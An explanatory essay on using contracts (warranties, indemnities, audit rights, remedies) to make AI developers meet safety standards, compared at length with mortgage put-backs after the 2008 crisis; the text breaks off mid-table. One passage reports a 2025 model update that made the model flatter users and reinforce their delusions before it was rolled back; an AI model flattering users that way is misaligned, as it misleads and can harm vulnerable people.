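# Can buyers of AI systems enforce safety standards on AI developers through contracts?

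## AI developers, their business customers and the contracts between them

Few organisations that use artificial intelligence train their own models. A small group of developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, trains large general-purpose models and sells access to them. The businesses and public bodies that buy access, for their own work or to build into a product, are the deployers. The contract for each sale can include safety promises, such as that the developer ran certain tests before releasing the model or that it will report a serious fault within days. If deployers could obtain such promises, and collect money or return the product when a developer broke them, developers would have a commercial reason to meet safety standards even where no law required it. How far this could work depends first on who has a contract with whom.

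### From the developer to the hospital

The AI supply chain runs from raw materials to finished AI products. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) define it as a network of organisations, in which one is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work. The recipient is downstream. Starting from 36 model providers, they searched public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026 and found about 9,700 organisations. The true number is probably higher, since private deals don't appear in such documents.

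A hospital that wants software to summarise patient records could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, where customers can rent models from many developers. Amazon is unlikely to take Anthropic to court, because it has a large financial interest in the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $74 billion on paper in April, and that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over the next decade.

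A software vendor now builds the record summariser on Bedrock, using Claude. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic, not Amazon, as the seller of Claude. By using the model, the vendor accepts Anthropic's terms and so has a contract with Anthropic. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, however, the vendor pays Amazon at Anthropic's rates, must also follow Amazon's policies, and accepts that Anthropic is not responsible for Amazon's platform. If the vendor had picked one of Meta's Llama models, or one of the OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download, AWS would have been the seller, with the developer's licence attached as additional terms. A buyer with a complaint therefore has to know which company made the model and which company sold it.

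The hospital signs with the vendor and may never deal with Anthropic. Vendors do pass their suppliers' terms on to their customers. Hyland, which makes document-management software, publishes *Additional AI Terms* (2026) that subject the models it provides through Bedrock to the terms of AWS and the model developers. Customers are therefore bound by the developers' restrictions, but it is much less clear that they benefit from the developers' promises. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the vendor to build products for its own customers, classed as "Users", but the contract is with the vendor. Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue on it, unless they name an outsider who may. Luma, which makes video models, names AWS in this way for one clause of its Bedrock terms. Without such a clause, the hospital would have to claim against the vendor and hope that the vendor then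 claimed against Anthropic.

A bank with its own engineers could skip the vendor and build on Claude directly. It would then have a contract with the developer, but it might not be able to change the terms. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the lawyers Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene describe standard agreements for individuals and small businesses, enterprise agreements for larger ones, and negotiated deals "for just the largest customers", with more protection usually costing more.

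This makes blame hard to assign. If the hospital's software puts a wrong dose into a summary, the error may have come from the model, the vendor's instructions to it, or the patient record. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a similar case, in which the maker of a health-care app further trains another organisation's language model, and a flaw in an upstream update can spread to many products that depend on it.

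### What the contracts can contain

Eight kinds of contract term matter for the rest of the argument. The examples are invented sentences that a developer might agree to in a contract with a hospital.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation | A statement of fact that a party makes to win the contract, or puts into it | "We tested this model for dosage errors before release." |
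| Warranty | A contractual promise that a stated fact is or will be true, with a remedy if it is not | "The model makes at most one dosage error per 1,000 records on the agreed test. If it makes more, we refund your fees." |
| Covenant | A promise to do something, or to refrain from it, while the contract runs | "We will tell you within 72 hours if we find a serious safety fault." |
| Indemnity | A promise to cover another party's specified losses, often those from claims by third parties | "If a patient sues you over the model's dosage error, we will pay the damages." |
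| Liability cap | A ceiling on what one party can owe the other | "We will never owe you more than one year's fees." |
| Disclaimer | A refusal to make a promise, including promises that the law would otherwise imply | "We supply the model as is and do not promise accurate answers." |
| Audit right | A right to inspect the other party's records or systems | "Once a year, an expert of your choice may examine our safety tests." |
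| Termination right | A right to end the contract, at will or after a stated event | "You may leave without penalty if a new version fails the agreed test." |

Lawyers usually write "represents and warrants" together, and *Representations & Warranties, Fraud, and Risk Shifting* (Schwarcz, 2024) treats the pair as a seller's assertions about the quality of what it sells. A seller that breaks a warranty in good faith normally owes contract damages. A seller that knew its statement was false has committed fraud, and a court may then award more than the contract allows. A covenant is a promise about conduct after signing, such as reporting faults within 72 hours. It cannot be true or false at signing, because the developer can only keep or break it later.

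People often confuse warranties with indemnities. Suppose the hospital runs the agreed test and finds five dosage errors per 1,000 records. The developer has broken its warranty and owes the refund, even though no patient has been harmed. Now suppose the model passes the test but makes its one permitted error on a real patient's record, and the patient sues. The developer has kept its warranty, so the hospital can recover only under the indemnity.

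Without the refund in that example, the hospital would have to show the difference in value between the model the developer promised and the one it delivered, and nobody has a good way to price that. Schwarcz describes the same difficulty with loans, where the parties settled on a fixed remedy. Often they also added a sole remedy clause, which limits the buyer to that one remedy for a breach. A developer that disclaims accuracy makes no promise about it, whereas a cap leaves the promise in place but limits how much the developer must pay for breaking it.

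AI developers publish policies on how they test models and when they would hold one back, but a buyer's reading such a policy before signing doesn't make it part of the contract. Fortnow and Kim explain in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services* that under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most US sales law, a seller's factual statements can become an express warranty, and that public statements and advertisements may count. But those rules cover sales of goods. A model that customers reach over the internet may well be a service, and then the provider's own terms would probably govern. Anthropic names several documents as part of its contract, including the usage policy that customers must obey, but none of those it names is a policy on safety testing. A buyer that wants to rely on such a policy should have a dated copy written into the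 contract.

### Why the buyer might make a good enforcer

An AI developer that depends on business customers for most of its revenue has to care what they think. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from enterprise customers who pay by use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026). Many of those customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and must pay much of that no matter how little its customers buy.

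But the threat to leave is weaker than it looks from those figures. Applications built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another, a form of lock-in that *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes. Anthropic has also been using lower prices to steer enterprise customers towards multi-year deals that they cannot cancel.

Buyers also see how the model performs in use. A nurse who spots a wrong dose in a model's summary has found a failure that the developer's tests may have missed, and has found it sooner than a regulator would. But the hospital and its vendor have a limited view. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) explains that companies that build applications send inputs and receive outputs, often without seeing the model's inner workings. They can know that an answer was wrong without knowing whether the developer skipped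 a test that would have caught it.

Contracts can also be put in place faster than statutes, because they need only the agreement of two parties rather than a legislature. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, Charkoudian and Tene observed that no AI-specific law yet covered most AI risks and that lawyers were dealing with them through individual contract clauses. In April 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* described sophisticated buyers pushing for performance warranties, audit rights and liability tied to outcomes. Vendors were resisting some of these terms, and the law firm saw the balance shifting only slowly, in deals where AI does critical work.

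Fortnow and Kim are much more pessimistic about contracts. In their view, companies use long, one-sided terms of service to escape duties that commercial law would otherwise place on them, and they argue that courts should refuse to enforce such terms until there are industry-specific rules for AI. They are mainly concerned with consumers, but a small clinic that clicks "accept" is hardly in a better position. A contract can exclude safety promises as well as include them, depending on the parties' bargaining power.

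### Deterrence and compensation

*Representations and Warranties* (McCoy and Wachter, 2017), a study of mortgage contracts, identifies two functions of these promises. The first is to compensate the buyer for the loss when the seller delivers something worse than it promised. The second is deterrence, which has to work earlier, when the seller decides how much care to take.

They also argue that the burden should fall on the seller because the seller can ensure quality at lower cost than the buyer can. This seems at least as true of AI. A developer can run a safety test once, with full access to the model, whereas a thousand hospitals would each have to run a worse version. The seller also knows more about the product. Schwarcz gives the example of a used car, whose owner knows whether it has been in an accident. Promising that it hasn't carries little risk only if that is true, so a buyer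 can learn something from an owner's refusal to promise.

Leaving reputation aside, a contract deters carelessness only if the likelihood that the developer will have to pay for a breach, multiplied by the size of the payment, is greater than the cost of taking care. Suppose a set of safety tests costs a developer $2 million, and skipping them would break a warranty and expose it to a $20 million payment. The developer expects to save money by skipping the tests unless it thinks the chance of having to pay is above 10%. If the contract caps liability at $3 million, that chance has to exceed 67%.

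A contract can compensate a buyer without deterring the seller. A seller that never expected to pay may have to pay years later, which helps the buyer but did nothing to prevent the harm. For safety, prevention matters more than compensation, because a refund does not bring back a patient who died of a wrong dose.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for enforcement by buyers can now be stated as six premises.

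1. The buyer can obtain a specific promise about safety.
2. The buyer can detect a breach of that promise and prove it.
3. The buyer can claim in time.
4. The seller can pay.
5. The buyer wants to enforce the promise.
6. The promise covers the harms that matter to the public, including those that fall on people outside the contract.

If all six premises hold, a developer that breaks its safety promises will have to pay, so it has reason to keep them. Premises 2 to 5 determine the likelihood of payment in the calculation above. If each of these four held 60% of the time, independently of the others, the developer would pay for about 13% of its breaches. That would be just enough to justify the $2 million of tests when $20 million is at stake, but far too little under the $3 million cap. Premises 1 and 6 determine whether the developer has promised the right thing.

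Mortgages are a useful comparison because American buyers of home loans relied on this same mechanism at enormous scale. A typical sale agreement contained more than 50 representations, warranties and covenants, as McCoy and Wachter report, and the seller had to buy back loans that breached them. The boom, the crash and the lawsuits that followed tested every premise of the mechanism. However, a loan is a fixed asset with a paper file that an investigator can reread years later, whereas a developer can keep changing a model after the sale. The mortgage record is therefore evidence of how the mechanism behaves, but it is not enough on its own to predict what will happen with AI.

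## How mortgage put-backs worked and what they achieved

Most American lenders sell the home loans they make. A later owner pools each loan with thousands of others and sells bonds, called mortgage-backed securities, whose holders receive the borrowers' payments. By the time a borrower defaults, the lender responsible for checking the application has already been paid, and the investors bear the loss. To give lenders a reason to check, the sale contracts let a buyer return any loan that didn't match the seller's promises, which is called a put-back.

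### From the lender to the bondholder

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress chartered to support home lending, buy most mortgages that meet their standard terms. During the housing boom of the early 2000s, a rival market called private-label securitization grew quickly. Wall Street banks in this market packaged loans into bonds without any government guarantee. Many of the loans were subprime, which means they went to people with damaged credit and carried higher interest rates.

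A private-label loan could pass from the lender to a larger bank that collected loans from many lenders, then to an investment bank, and finally to a trust that issued the bonds. McCoy and Wachter explain that sellers often made promises to the next buyer at each step, so one bad loan could lead to a series of claims, each by a buyer against its seller. For investors to get a loan sent back, the holders of at least 25% of a bond issue typically had to vote to make the trustee pursue a claim, and they could sue directly only if the trustee then did nothing.

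Of the 50 or more promises in a typical sale contract, a handful gave rise to most disputes. The seller promised that the loans:

- matched their description, including the borrower's credit score, whether the borrower lived in the house, and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the value of the house);
- had no history of missed payments, and would have none in the first three months;
- involved no fraud or misrepresentation by anyone;
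- complied with the law;
- met the agreed underwriting standards, the rules for deciding who may borrow and how much.

If a statement was wrong, and the error materially reduced the loan's value or harmed the buyer's interest in it, the seller was in breach, even if it could not have known of the error. The seller was therefore liable for its borrowers' lies as well as its own. After prompt written notice, it had 90 days to cure the defect. It could supply a missing document, but it could not fix a credit score that had been too low from the start. If the defect remained, the buyer could make the seller repurchase the loan at the original purchase price, or accept a different loan in exchange. The standard contract made this the sole remedy, though many buyers later sued for damages.

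### One defective loan

In an invented example, a lender lends $240,000 on a house worth $300,000. It describes this as the only loan on the house, with a loan-to-value ratio of 80%. In fact, the borrower took out a second mortgage of $60,000 the same week and owes the full value of the house. The lender sells the $240,000 loan to a bank at face value and promises that the description is accurate. The bank makes the same promise when it sells the loan to a trust. To keep the sums simple, the borrower pays only interest, so the balance on the first loan stays at $240,000.

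Two years later, house prices have fallen by 30% and the borrower has lost their job. The house is worth $210,000 and the debts total $300,000, so the borrower cannot repay them by selling, and stops paying. If the trust forecloses, it will have about $170,000 left after legal costs and unpaid interest. An investigator compares the loan file with the borrower's credit record and finds the second mortgage. The trustee sends notice, the 90 days run out, and the bank has to pay $240,000 for a loan that will bring in about $170,000.

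| | House rises to $360,000 | House falls to $210,000, no put-back | House falls to $210,000, put-back succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust receives | $240,000 from the borrower | $170,000 from foreclosure | $240,000 from the bank |
| Trust's loss | None | $70,000 | None |
| Bank's loss | None | None | $70,000 |

The bank can make the same claim against the lender, provided the lender is still in business.

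The description was equally false in all three columns, but when the house rises in value, the borrower can sell it and repay both mortgages, so nobody has a reason to check the loan file. A buyer could in principle return a loan before any default if the error had reduced the loan's value, but McCoy and Wachter write that buyers let relatively small errors pass until the borrower defaulted.

A successful put-back also moves the whole $70,000 loss to the seller, even though much of it came from the fall in house prices and the lost job. After the crash, sellers complained that buyers were using paperwork errors as a pretext to return loans that borrowers had stopped paying because of divorce or unemployment. The remedy was harsh, but for years hardly any buyers used it.

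### Almost no claims until prices fell

McCoy and Wachter found virtually no enforcement during the boom. While prices rose, a borrower in trouble could usually refinance or sell, which paid off the loan, so its defects no longer mattered. Among subprime loans with adjustable rates, the riskiest part of the market, the share at least 90 days behind or in foreclosure rose from 5.6% in July 2005 to 8.2% a year later and 20% by the end of 2007. Yet the number of repurchase requests in 2006 was still modest. The rating agency Fitch traced those early requests mainly to borrowers who had missed one of their first payments, a breach that anyone can prove from the payment records.

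Lenders ignored even objective promises, such as a ceiling on the loan-to-value ratio, so vague drafting doesn't explain why they broke their promises. They did so because a lender that kept to the ceiling lost customers to one that didn't.

Cost may explain part of it. *Unenforceable Securitization Contracts*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, compares loans with ordinary goods. A buyer of goods can see when they don't work, but a buyer of loans often had a promise about how the lender had made them, and a carefully made loan looks the same on paper as a careless one. The buyer had to reconstruct what the lender did, loan by loan, and prove the loss on each one separately, since every borrower owed a different amount. The article concludes that nobody enforced these contracts as written, and that lenders expected this and screened their borrowers less. That is plausible for private-label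 trusts during the boom, but too strong a claim about mortgage contracts in general, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac later collected a great deal of money.

### What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collected

Between January 2009 and the third quarter of 2015, the two companies collected $76.1 billion from more than 3,000 firms under their repurchase rights. They withdrew or stopped pursuing another $61.9 billion of demands, according to the trade figures that McCoy and Wachter cite. They therefore collected on roughly 55% of resolved demands by value. These are gross amounts. A seller that repurchases a loan gets the loan in return, so it loses less than it pays, as with the $70,000 loss in the example above.

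This is more than twice what the rating agency Standard & Poor's had estimated in 2011 for the whole industry's liability on such claims. The payments could not have done much to deter careless lending. If professional analysts were still underestimating the total by more than half in 2011, lenders are unlikely to have foreseen it in 2005, when they were deciding how carefully to check applications.

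The put-backs covered a small part of the losses. Barr (2011), in *Fannie and Freddie's biggest deadbeats*, reported that banks had paid $21 billion in buybacks by the summer of 2010, about 13% of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's credit losses since the government took them over in 2008. The share may have grown later as more claims came in. But most losses could never be recovered this way, because a seller who had described a loan truthfully was not in breach of contract when the loan went bad. In one group of conventional fixed-rate loans with full documentation, claims amounted to less than 2% of the original balances.

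The totals also depended on how thoroughly the buyer reviewed its loans. FHFA-OIG (2011), the inspector general's office at Freddie Mac's regulator, examined a $1.35 billion settlement between Freddie Mac and Bank of America. Freddie Mac had not been reviewing loans that ran into trouble three to five years after the lender made them. More than 300,000 loans went unreviewed as a result, according to passages of the report quoted by the radio station KETR (2011), and a senior examiner warned that this could be costing Freddie Mac billions of dollars.

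It is hard to say how much Freddie Mac lost by not reviewing more loans. Swanson's *OIG Reports on Progress since Review of Bank of America Repurchase Settlement* gives Freddie Mac's figures for the loans it reviewed from 2005 to July 2010. It demanded repurchase of 59,513 out of 250,833, or about 24%. The same rate would have produced some 70,000 further demands from the unreviewed loans. The rate would probably have been lower, though, since a borrower who has paid for three years is less likely to have been a bad risk from the beginning. Freddie Mac later changed its policy and began to review far more of the loans that had defaulted after their second year (FHFA-OIG 2012).

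The money came years after the loans were made. Inside Mortgage Finance's *GSE Buyback Activity Still Going Strong in Late 2012* (2013) reports $20.1 billion of buyback demands pending or in dispute at the end of 2012. Just over half concerned loans from 2007, which were by then five years old.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had also bought private-label bonds as an investment. Their regulator sued 18 financial institutions over those purchases and had collected $18.2 billion in settlements by the end of 2014. That sum often appears beside the put-back figures but should be kept separate. The regulator alleged breaches of securities law, and in some cases fraud, in the sale of the bonds, and did not ask the sellers to take back individual loans under a contract. The $18.2 billion is evidence of what a government plaintiff can recover under a statute, so the $76.1 billion is the better measure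 of what the contractual promises were worth.

### How often the descriptions were false

Repurchase demands are a poor guide to how many promises sellers broke, because buyers mostly examined loans that had already failed. In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2013) used a method that did not depend on anyone making a claim. They compared what investors had been told about private-label loans from 2005 to 2007 with the borrowers' files at Equifax, a credit bureau. Equifax matched the two sets of records on more than 25 variables. The researchers kept only the matches in which Equifax had the most confidence, which left about 1.9 million loans.

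They looked for two kinds of false statement. One was that the borrower lived in the house, which matters because people are more likely to default on a property they don't live in. For each of the 1.56 million loans described this way, they checked the postal code of the borrower's mailing address every month for a year. If it never matched the postal code of the house, they counted the description as false. The other was that the house carried no second mortgage. For about 855,000 loans, they searched the credit files for another mortgage that began within 45 days of the first, as in the invented example above.

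More than 6% of the borrowers reported as living in the house did not live there, and more than 7% of the loans reported as having no second mortgage behind them had one. Over 9% of all the loans had at least one of these two misstatements. In the version published two years later under the same title, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) found false information about the borrower's stake in the house in 7% to 14% of loans, depending on the definition.

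The occupancy figure is inferred from borrowers' mailing addresses, so some loans will be misclassified. Someone who lives in the house but collects mail in another town would be flagged, and an investor who rents out a house near their own would be missed. But the flagged loans performed as one would expect if their descriptions were false. Their borrowers were about 9 percentage points more likely to fall 90 days behind within two years than similar borrowers whose loans were described truthfully, an increase of more than 60% on the average rate. Piskorski and colleagues found no such gap among loans whose records differed only through likely clerical mismatches.

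Some sellers evidently knew that their descriptions of the loans were false. The available internal records of one large subprime lender showed nearly all of the second mortgages that investors had not been told about. The false addresses seem to have come in earlier, from the borrower or the broker. This difference doesn't matter for a put-back, because the seller had promised that the description was true, whoever falsified it. Piskorski and colleagues estimated that if the rest of the private-label market was like their sample, investors could have tried to return loans with a combined balance of up to $160 billion over these two faults alone.

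Other researchers who looked for more kinds of fault found higher rates. *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020), a review of research on fraud in the crisis, reports that 48.8% of private-label loans had a false address, a hidden second mortgage or an inflated appraisal, a figure from an earlier study that Griffin co-wrote. Much of the increase comes from the appraisals, which that study judged against a statistical estimate of each house's value. Such an estimate is easier to dispute than the existence of a second mortgage. Griffin also discloses a stake in the question, as the owner of one firm that consults on mortgage fraud cases and another that is suing banks over such loans. But even the lowest of these estimates means that sellers broke specific, checkable promises on a very large number of loans.

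### Whether the promises made the boom worse

McCoy and Wachter conclude from this history, first, that the promises did not deter careless lending. While contracts made sellers liable for defects, loan-to-value ratios rose noticeably between 2002 and 2006, and subprime and other nontraditional loans grew from 20% of new lending to 50% over roughly the same years. Lenders also increasingly combined several risks in a single loan, such as a small deposit and no proof of income.

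Nobody can observe how lenders would have behaved without the contracts, so it is hard to tell how much the contracts deterred bad lending. Loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac came with stronger and more uniform promises than private-label loans, and they defaulted less often on average. This is consistent with strong promises having a small deterrent effect, but the two companies also bought safer kinds of loan to begin with, which could explain some or all of the difference.

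McCoy and Wachter also argue that the promises gave investors false assurance. Investors who expected the threat of put-backs to keep lenders honest had less reason to inspect the loans. With less inspection, careless lending spread further, and investors paid too much for the resulting bonds. On this account, an unenforced warranty is worse than none, because buyers without a warranty would know they had to inspect what they were buying.

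Their evidence is that rating agencies advertised their review of the promises in every private-label deal, and that banking regulators and government investigators concluded after the crash that investors had trusted the promises too much. This shows that the industry thought the promises reassured people, but not that any investor inspected less because of them. The study by Piskorski and colleagues gives some indirect support. Lenders charged slightly higher interest on the misdescribed loans, so they had some idea of the risk, but pools with more of these loans did not offer investors a higher yield or a larger cushion against losses. Investors seem not to have known which pools were worse, though this doesn't mean they believed all of them were clean.

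### The objection that nobody was fooled

In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), the Federal Reserve economists Foote, Gerardi and Willen reject the view that investors were deceived. They argue that investors had plenty of information and used it well. Sellers openly labelled loans for which nobody had verified the borrower's income, and they published monthly data on the loans in each pool. Investors, like almost everyone else, were wrong about future house prices.

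In an August 2005 report, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers predicted the losses on a pool of subprime loans under several assumptions about house prices. In the worst case, which they called "meltdown", prices would fall by 5% a year for three years and the pool would lose 17.1% of its value. Prices fell about twice as fast, and by 2012 forecasters expected losses of about 22%. The analysts therefore understood fairly well how the loans would perform if prices fell, but they gave the meltdown a probability of only 5%.

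Foote and colleagues also point out that six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 owned companies that made subprime loans. Executives at Bear Stearns, the bank most closely involved in the business, had put their own money into the funds that collapsed. This suggests that the sellers didn't know the loans were bad, since people who knowingly sell bad loans don't usually keep so much of the risk themselves.

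They also argue from theory that investors must have thought hidden defects in mortgages hardly mattered. A sensible buyer of a used car with a broken odometer doesn't believe the owner's claim that it has done 90,000 miles, and offers less or walks away. If investors had been similarly worried about hidden defects, the mortgage market should have shrunk, but it grew enormously. Defects would hardly matter to investors who expected rising house prices to cover the debt whenever a borrower defaulted.

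The trio replied to Piskorski and colleagues in the Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013). They took the highest rate of misrepresentation in the Piskorski study, 15% of loans, and assumed that such loans were 1.6 times as likely to default as accurately described ones. An investor who believed every description would then see defaults at 1.09 times the forecast (0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 1.6), or 8.72% if the forecast was 8%. Actual defaults on subprime loans from 2006 were about 40 percentage points above expectations, and misrepresentation accounts for at most 0.72 of those points. The trio argue that even this is too high, because investors based their forecasts on the past performance of loans that sellers had *described* as owner-occupied, and those records already included the usual share of misrepresented loans.

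The estimate depends on its inputs, but the conclusion holds even with Griffin's 48.8% in place of 15%. With the same factor of 1.6, misrepresentation would still explain only about 2.3 of the 40 points, so false descriptions alone do not account for an outcome so much worse than the 8% forecast.

Griffin argues that dishonest lenders helped to cause the fall in house prices by lending to people who couldn't repay. Those borrowers bid up houses, and prices collapsed when the lending stopped. In areas where the worst lenders had a large share of the market, prices rose by 60.9% between 2003 and 2006 and fell by 32.5% in the following bust. Where their share was small, prices rose by 25.9% and fell by 5.4%. If the lending caused this difference, the Atlanta Fed calculation leaves out the main way it did damage. Griffin concedes that the comparison doesn't prove this, and the lenders may have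 gone where prices were already starting to rise quickly, though some related tests suggest that the lending did affect prices.

Griffin also disputes the argument that the banks' own losses show they deceived nobody. Several large banks had bet against the riskier mortgage bonds while holding the supposedly safe ones, which lost value before the banks could sell them. In settlements with the US Department of Justice, banks also acknowledged passing loans they knew to be defective, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody was deceived. But Griffin finds no consensus on whether senior bankers saw the crash coming, and banks that knew about bad loans could still have been too optimistic about house prices.

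On balance, the false-assurance argument is the weakest part of McCoy and Wachter's case. Investors missed many false descriptions, but it is far from clear whether they relied on the warranties or would have bought much less if the descriptions had been true. There is much stronger evidence that the warranties failed as a deterrent, and Foote and colleagues give a reason for that failure unrelated to drafting or litigation.

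### If the seller shares the buyer's mistake

Suppose that checking every borrower's address and debts would cost a lender $300 a loan, and that one loan in ten is defective. If house prices fall, 30% of the defective loans default, and the buyer catches and returns every one of them, costing the lender $70,000 each. If prices don't fall, the buyer returns no loans. In a downturn, the lender would lose an average of 0.1 × 0.3 × $70,000 = $2,100 for every loan it made, so it should expect checking to save money only if it thinks the chance of a downturn is above about 14% ($300 ÷ $2,100). A lender that agrees with Lehman's 5% will skip the checks even though enforcement is perfect, because it thinks the losses that would trigger enforcement are unlikely.

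Returning defective loans sooner would not help much, because an optimistic lender considers them good assets and doesn't greatly mind taking them back. Foote and colleagues make the same argument about rules that require lenders to keep a share of the loans they sell, since lenders will gladly keep that share in a boom.

A fixed charge for each false statement would give the lender a reason to check loans whatever it believed about house prices. If the buyer checked half of the loans soon after the sale and charged $10,000 for every false description, whether or not the borrower was paying, a lender that skipped the $300 check would expect to lose 0.1 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $500 a loan. US courts generally refuse to enforce a pure penalty, so the parties would have to defend the charge as a reasonable estimate of the buyer's loss.

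AI developers may well be like the optimistic lender. A developer that believes its model is safe will promise to pay for any harm the model causes, and will see no reason to spend more on testing. If Foote and colleagues are right about mortgages, a buyer would do better to require a payment if the developer skips an agreed test, even when nothing has gone wrong. The buyer would still have to find out that the developer had skipped the test, which is harder than checking an address against a credit file.

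## What a put-back would mean for an AI model

A loan put-back reverses a sale, leaving the buyer roughly where it would have been without the purchase. The seller repays the outstanding balance, often with the premium that the buyer paid, according to *Sunsets and Loan Repurchase Provisions* (2026), a guide to current loan contracts by the law firm Goodwin. For a loan with $500,000 outstanding and a 2% premium, the seller would pay $510,000.

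A hospital group that has used an AI model for a year has nothing like a loan to hand back. It bought answers, and those answers are already in its patients' records. If it stops using the model, the developer gets back only some computing capacity to sell to someone else. Even a buyer that runs its own copy of a model can only delete it. The buyer's potential loss also has little to do with the price. The buyer of a loan can rarely lose much more than it paid, but a hospital group that pays $2 million a year for a model could face $40 million of claims from injured patients.

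### The nearest equivalents

A contract for a model would have to combine several remedies, each of which does part of what a put-back does for a loan.

| Remedy | What the hospital group would get | What it would still lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund of fees | The $2 million it paid for the year | Money for any loss above the fees |
| Termination without penalty | Freedom to leave before the contract ends | A replacement, and compensation for past harm |
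| Rollback | The version that worked before a faulty update | Protection from flaws that the earlier version shares |
| Repair within a deadline | A corrected model, for example within 30 days | Correction of the records already written |
| Migration costs | The cost of moving to another model and testing it | Help if no other model is good enough |
| Indemnity for third-party claims | Payment of the damages when a patient sues | Its own losses, such as staff time spent rechecking records |
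| Money in escrow | A sum that a third party already holds and can pay out quickly | Anything above the sum deposited |

Lawyers already recommend several of these remedies to buyers. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) lists rollback, termination, help moving to another supplier, and service credits (discounts on later bills). This advice isn't evidence that developers accept such terms.

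*Pro-Buyer AI Addendum*, a sample contract by Lutz, Rubin and colleagues, drafted with an American Bar Association task force, comes closer to a put-back. If the AI system appears to infringe someone's intellectual property and the seller cannot fix this within 30 days, the buyer may end the contract, recover all the fees it paid for the infringing service, and claim damages. But an unsafe model does not trigger the refund. The hospital group would instead have to prove its losses under a separate clause, which makes the seller liable even for the system's unpredictable behaviour.

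Rollback can work quickly when the developer is willing. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model more flattering, then reversed it a week later after many users complained that it reinforced people's delusions. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues describe the case in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI whose lead author works for an AI insurer. However, developers also retire old models, so a right to roll back is worth little unless the developer has promised to keep the earlier version running.

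Leaving may be easier than it sounds, because most companies that build applications keep a backup model from another developer, according to Trout and colleagues. But the hospital group would still have to test the backup, because a model that can keep a service running during an outage isn't necessarily safe for summarising patient records.

Neither the National Law Review's list nor the sample contract includes escrow. Under an escrow arrangement, the developer would deposit, say, $2 million with a bank when it signs. The bank would pay the hospital group if an agreed expert found a breach, and otherwise return the money to the developer at the end. This would deal with late payment and, if the lawyers drafted it well, with the developer's bankruptcy. But it would be expensive, since a developer with 500 such customers would have $1 billion it couldn't use.

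It might be cheaper to hold back part of each month's fee and release it as evidence comes in. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) studies how to pay a provider when the buyer cannot see the provider's effort and the contract may end at any time. The best contracts turn out to follow a likelihood ratio, a running measure of how much better the results fit one level of effort than another. Suppose the developer promised one dosage error per 1,000 records and the hospital group finds five in the first 1,000. That result is about 58 times as likely at a true rate of five per 1,000 as at the promised rate.

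### Three safety promises

Each of these remedies needs a broken promise to trigger it. In a loan sale, the promises were mostly about facts concerning the borrower and the house. A buyer of an AI model could ask for promises about what the developer does, and three of these would be specific enough to tell whether the developer had broken them.

The hospital group could ask the developer to promise testing before release: "Before you use any version of the model, we will run every test in Schedule A on that version and send you the full results." The developer would breach this promise if it skipped a test, tested a different version or left out a bad result. A poor score would not be a breach, so a buyer that wants a minimum score has to write one into the contract.

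It could also ask for notice of incidents: "If any of our staff learns that the model has contributed to a death, a serious injury or a loss above $1 million at any customer, we will tell you within 72 hours." Only a failure to report in time would breach this promise. The words "at any customer" matter most, because the hospital group would learn about faults it hasn't yet encountered. The 72 hours would start when any employee learns of the incident, so the developer couldn't gain time by keeping the news from its lawyers.

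Finally, the buyer could ask for re-testing: "We will not make a material change to the model until we have repeated the Schedule A tests on the changed version." The contract could define a material change as any change to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its answers), its standing instructions or its safety filters. The developer would breach the promise if it released a change before testing it. But the promise only protects against problems that the Schedule A tests can detect. If Schedule A had contained no test for flattery, OpenAI could have kept this promise and still released the GPT-4o update.

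A loan buyer normally has to prove that a breach materially reduced the loan's value, and that rule would be a bigger obstacle here. Goodwin gives the example of a lender that got a borrower's debt-to-income ratio wrong by a quarter of a point, when the correct figure was still within the limit. If AI contracts copied this rule, a developer that skipped a test could reply that the model would have passed anyway, and the hospital group would struggle to disprove this. Some loan buyers negotiate a list of promises whose breach automatically counts as material. An AI buyer should want the testing promise on such a list.

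### What a breach would cost the developer

Several things reduce the payment that a developer should expect to make for breaking one of these promises. For a single contract:

The seller's expected cost of a breach is the smaller of the buyer's loss and the liability cap, multiplied by the chance of detection, the chance of proof, the chance that the seller can pay, and a discount for delay.

The following numbers are invented. The buyer loses $40 million from a breach, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, $2 million. The buyer has a 50% chance of detecting the breach and, if it does, a 40% chance of proving it. The developer has a 90% chance of being able to pay. Because payment would come years later, the developer values each dollar of it at 80 cents today. The developer's expected cost from the breach is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $2 million = $288,000. Without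 the cap, it would be $5.76 million.

The cap matters far more than anything else in this example. Removing it would multiply the $288,000 by 20, while perfect detection would only double it.

Now suppose the developer breaches the contract by leaving out a safeguard that costs $50 million, and 500 buyers have the same contract and would suffer the same loss.

| | $2 million cap | No cap |
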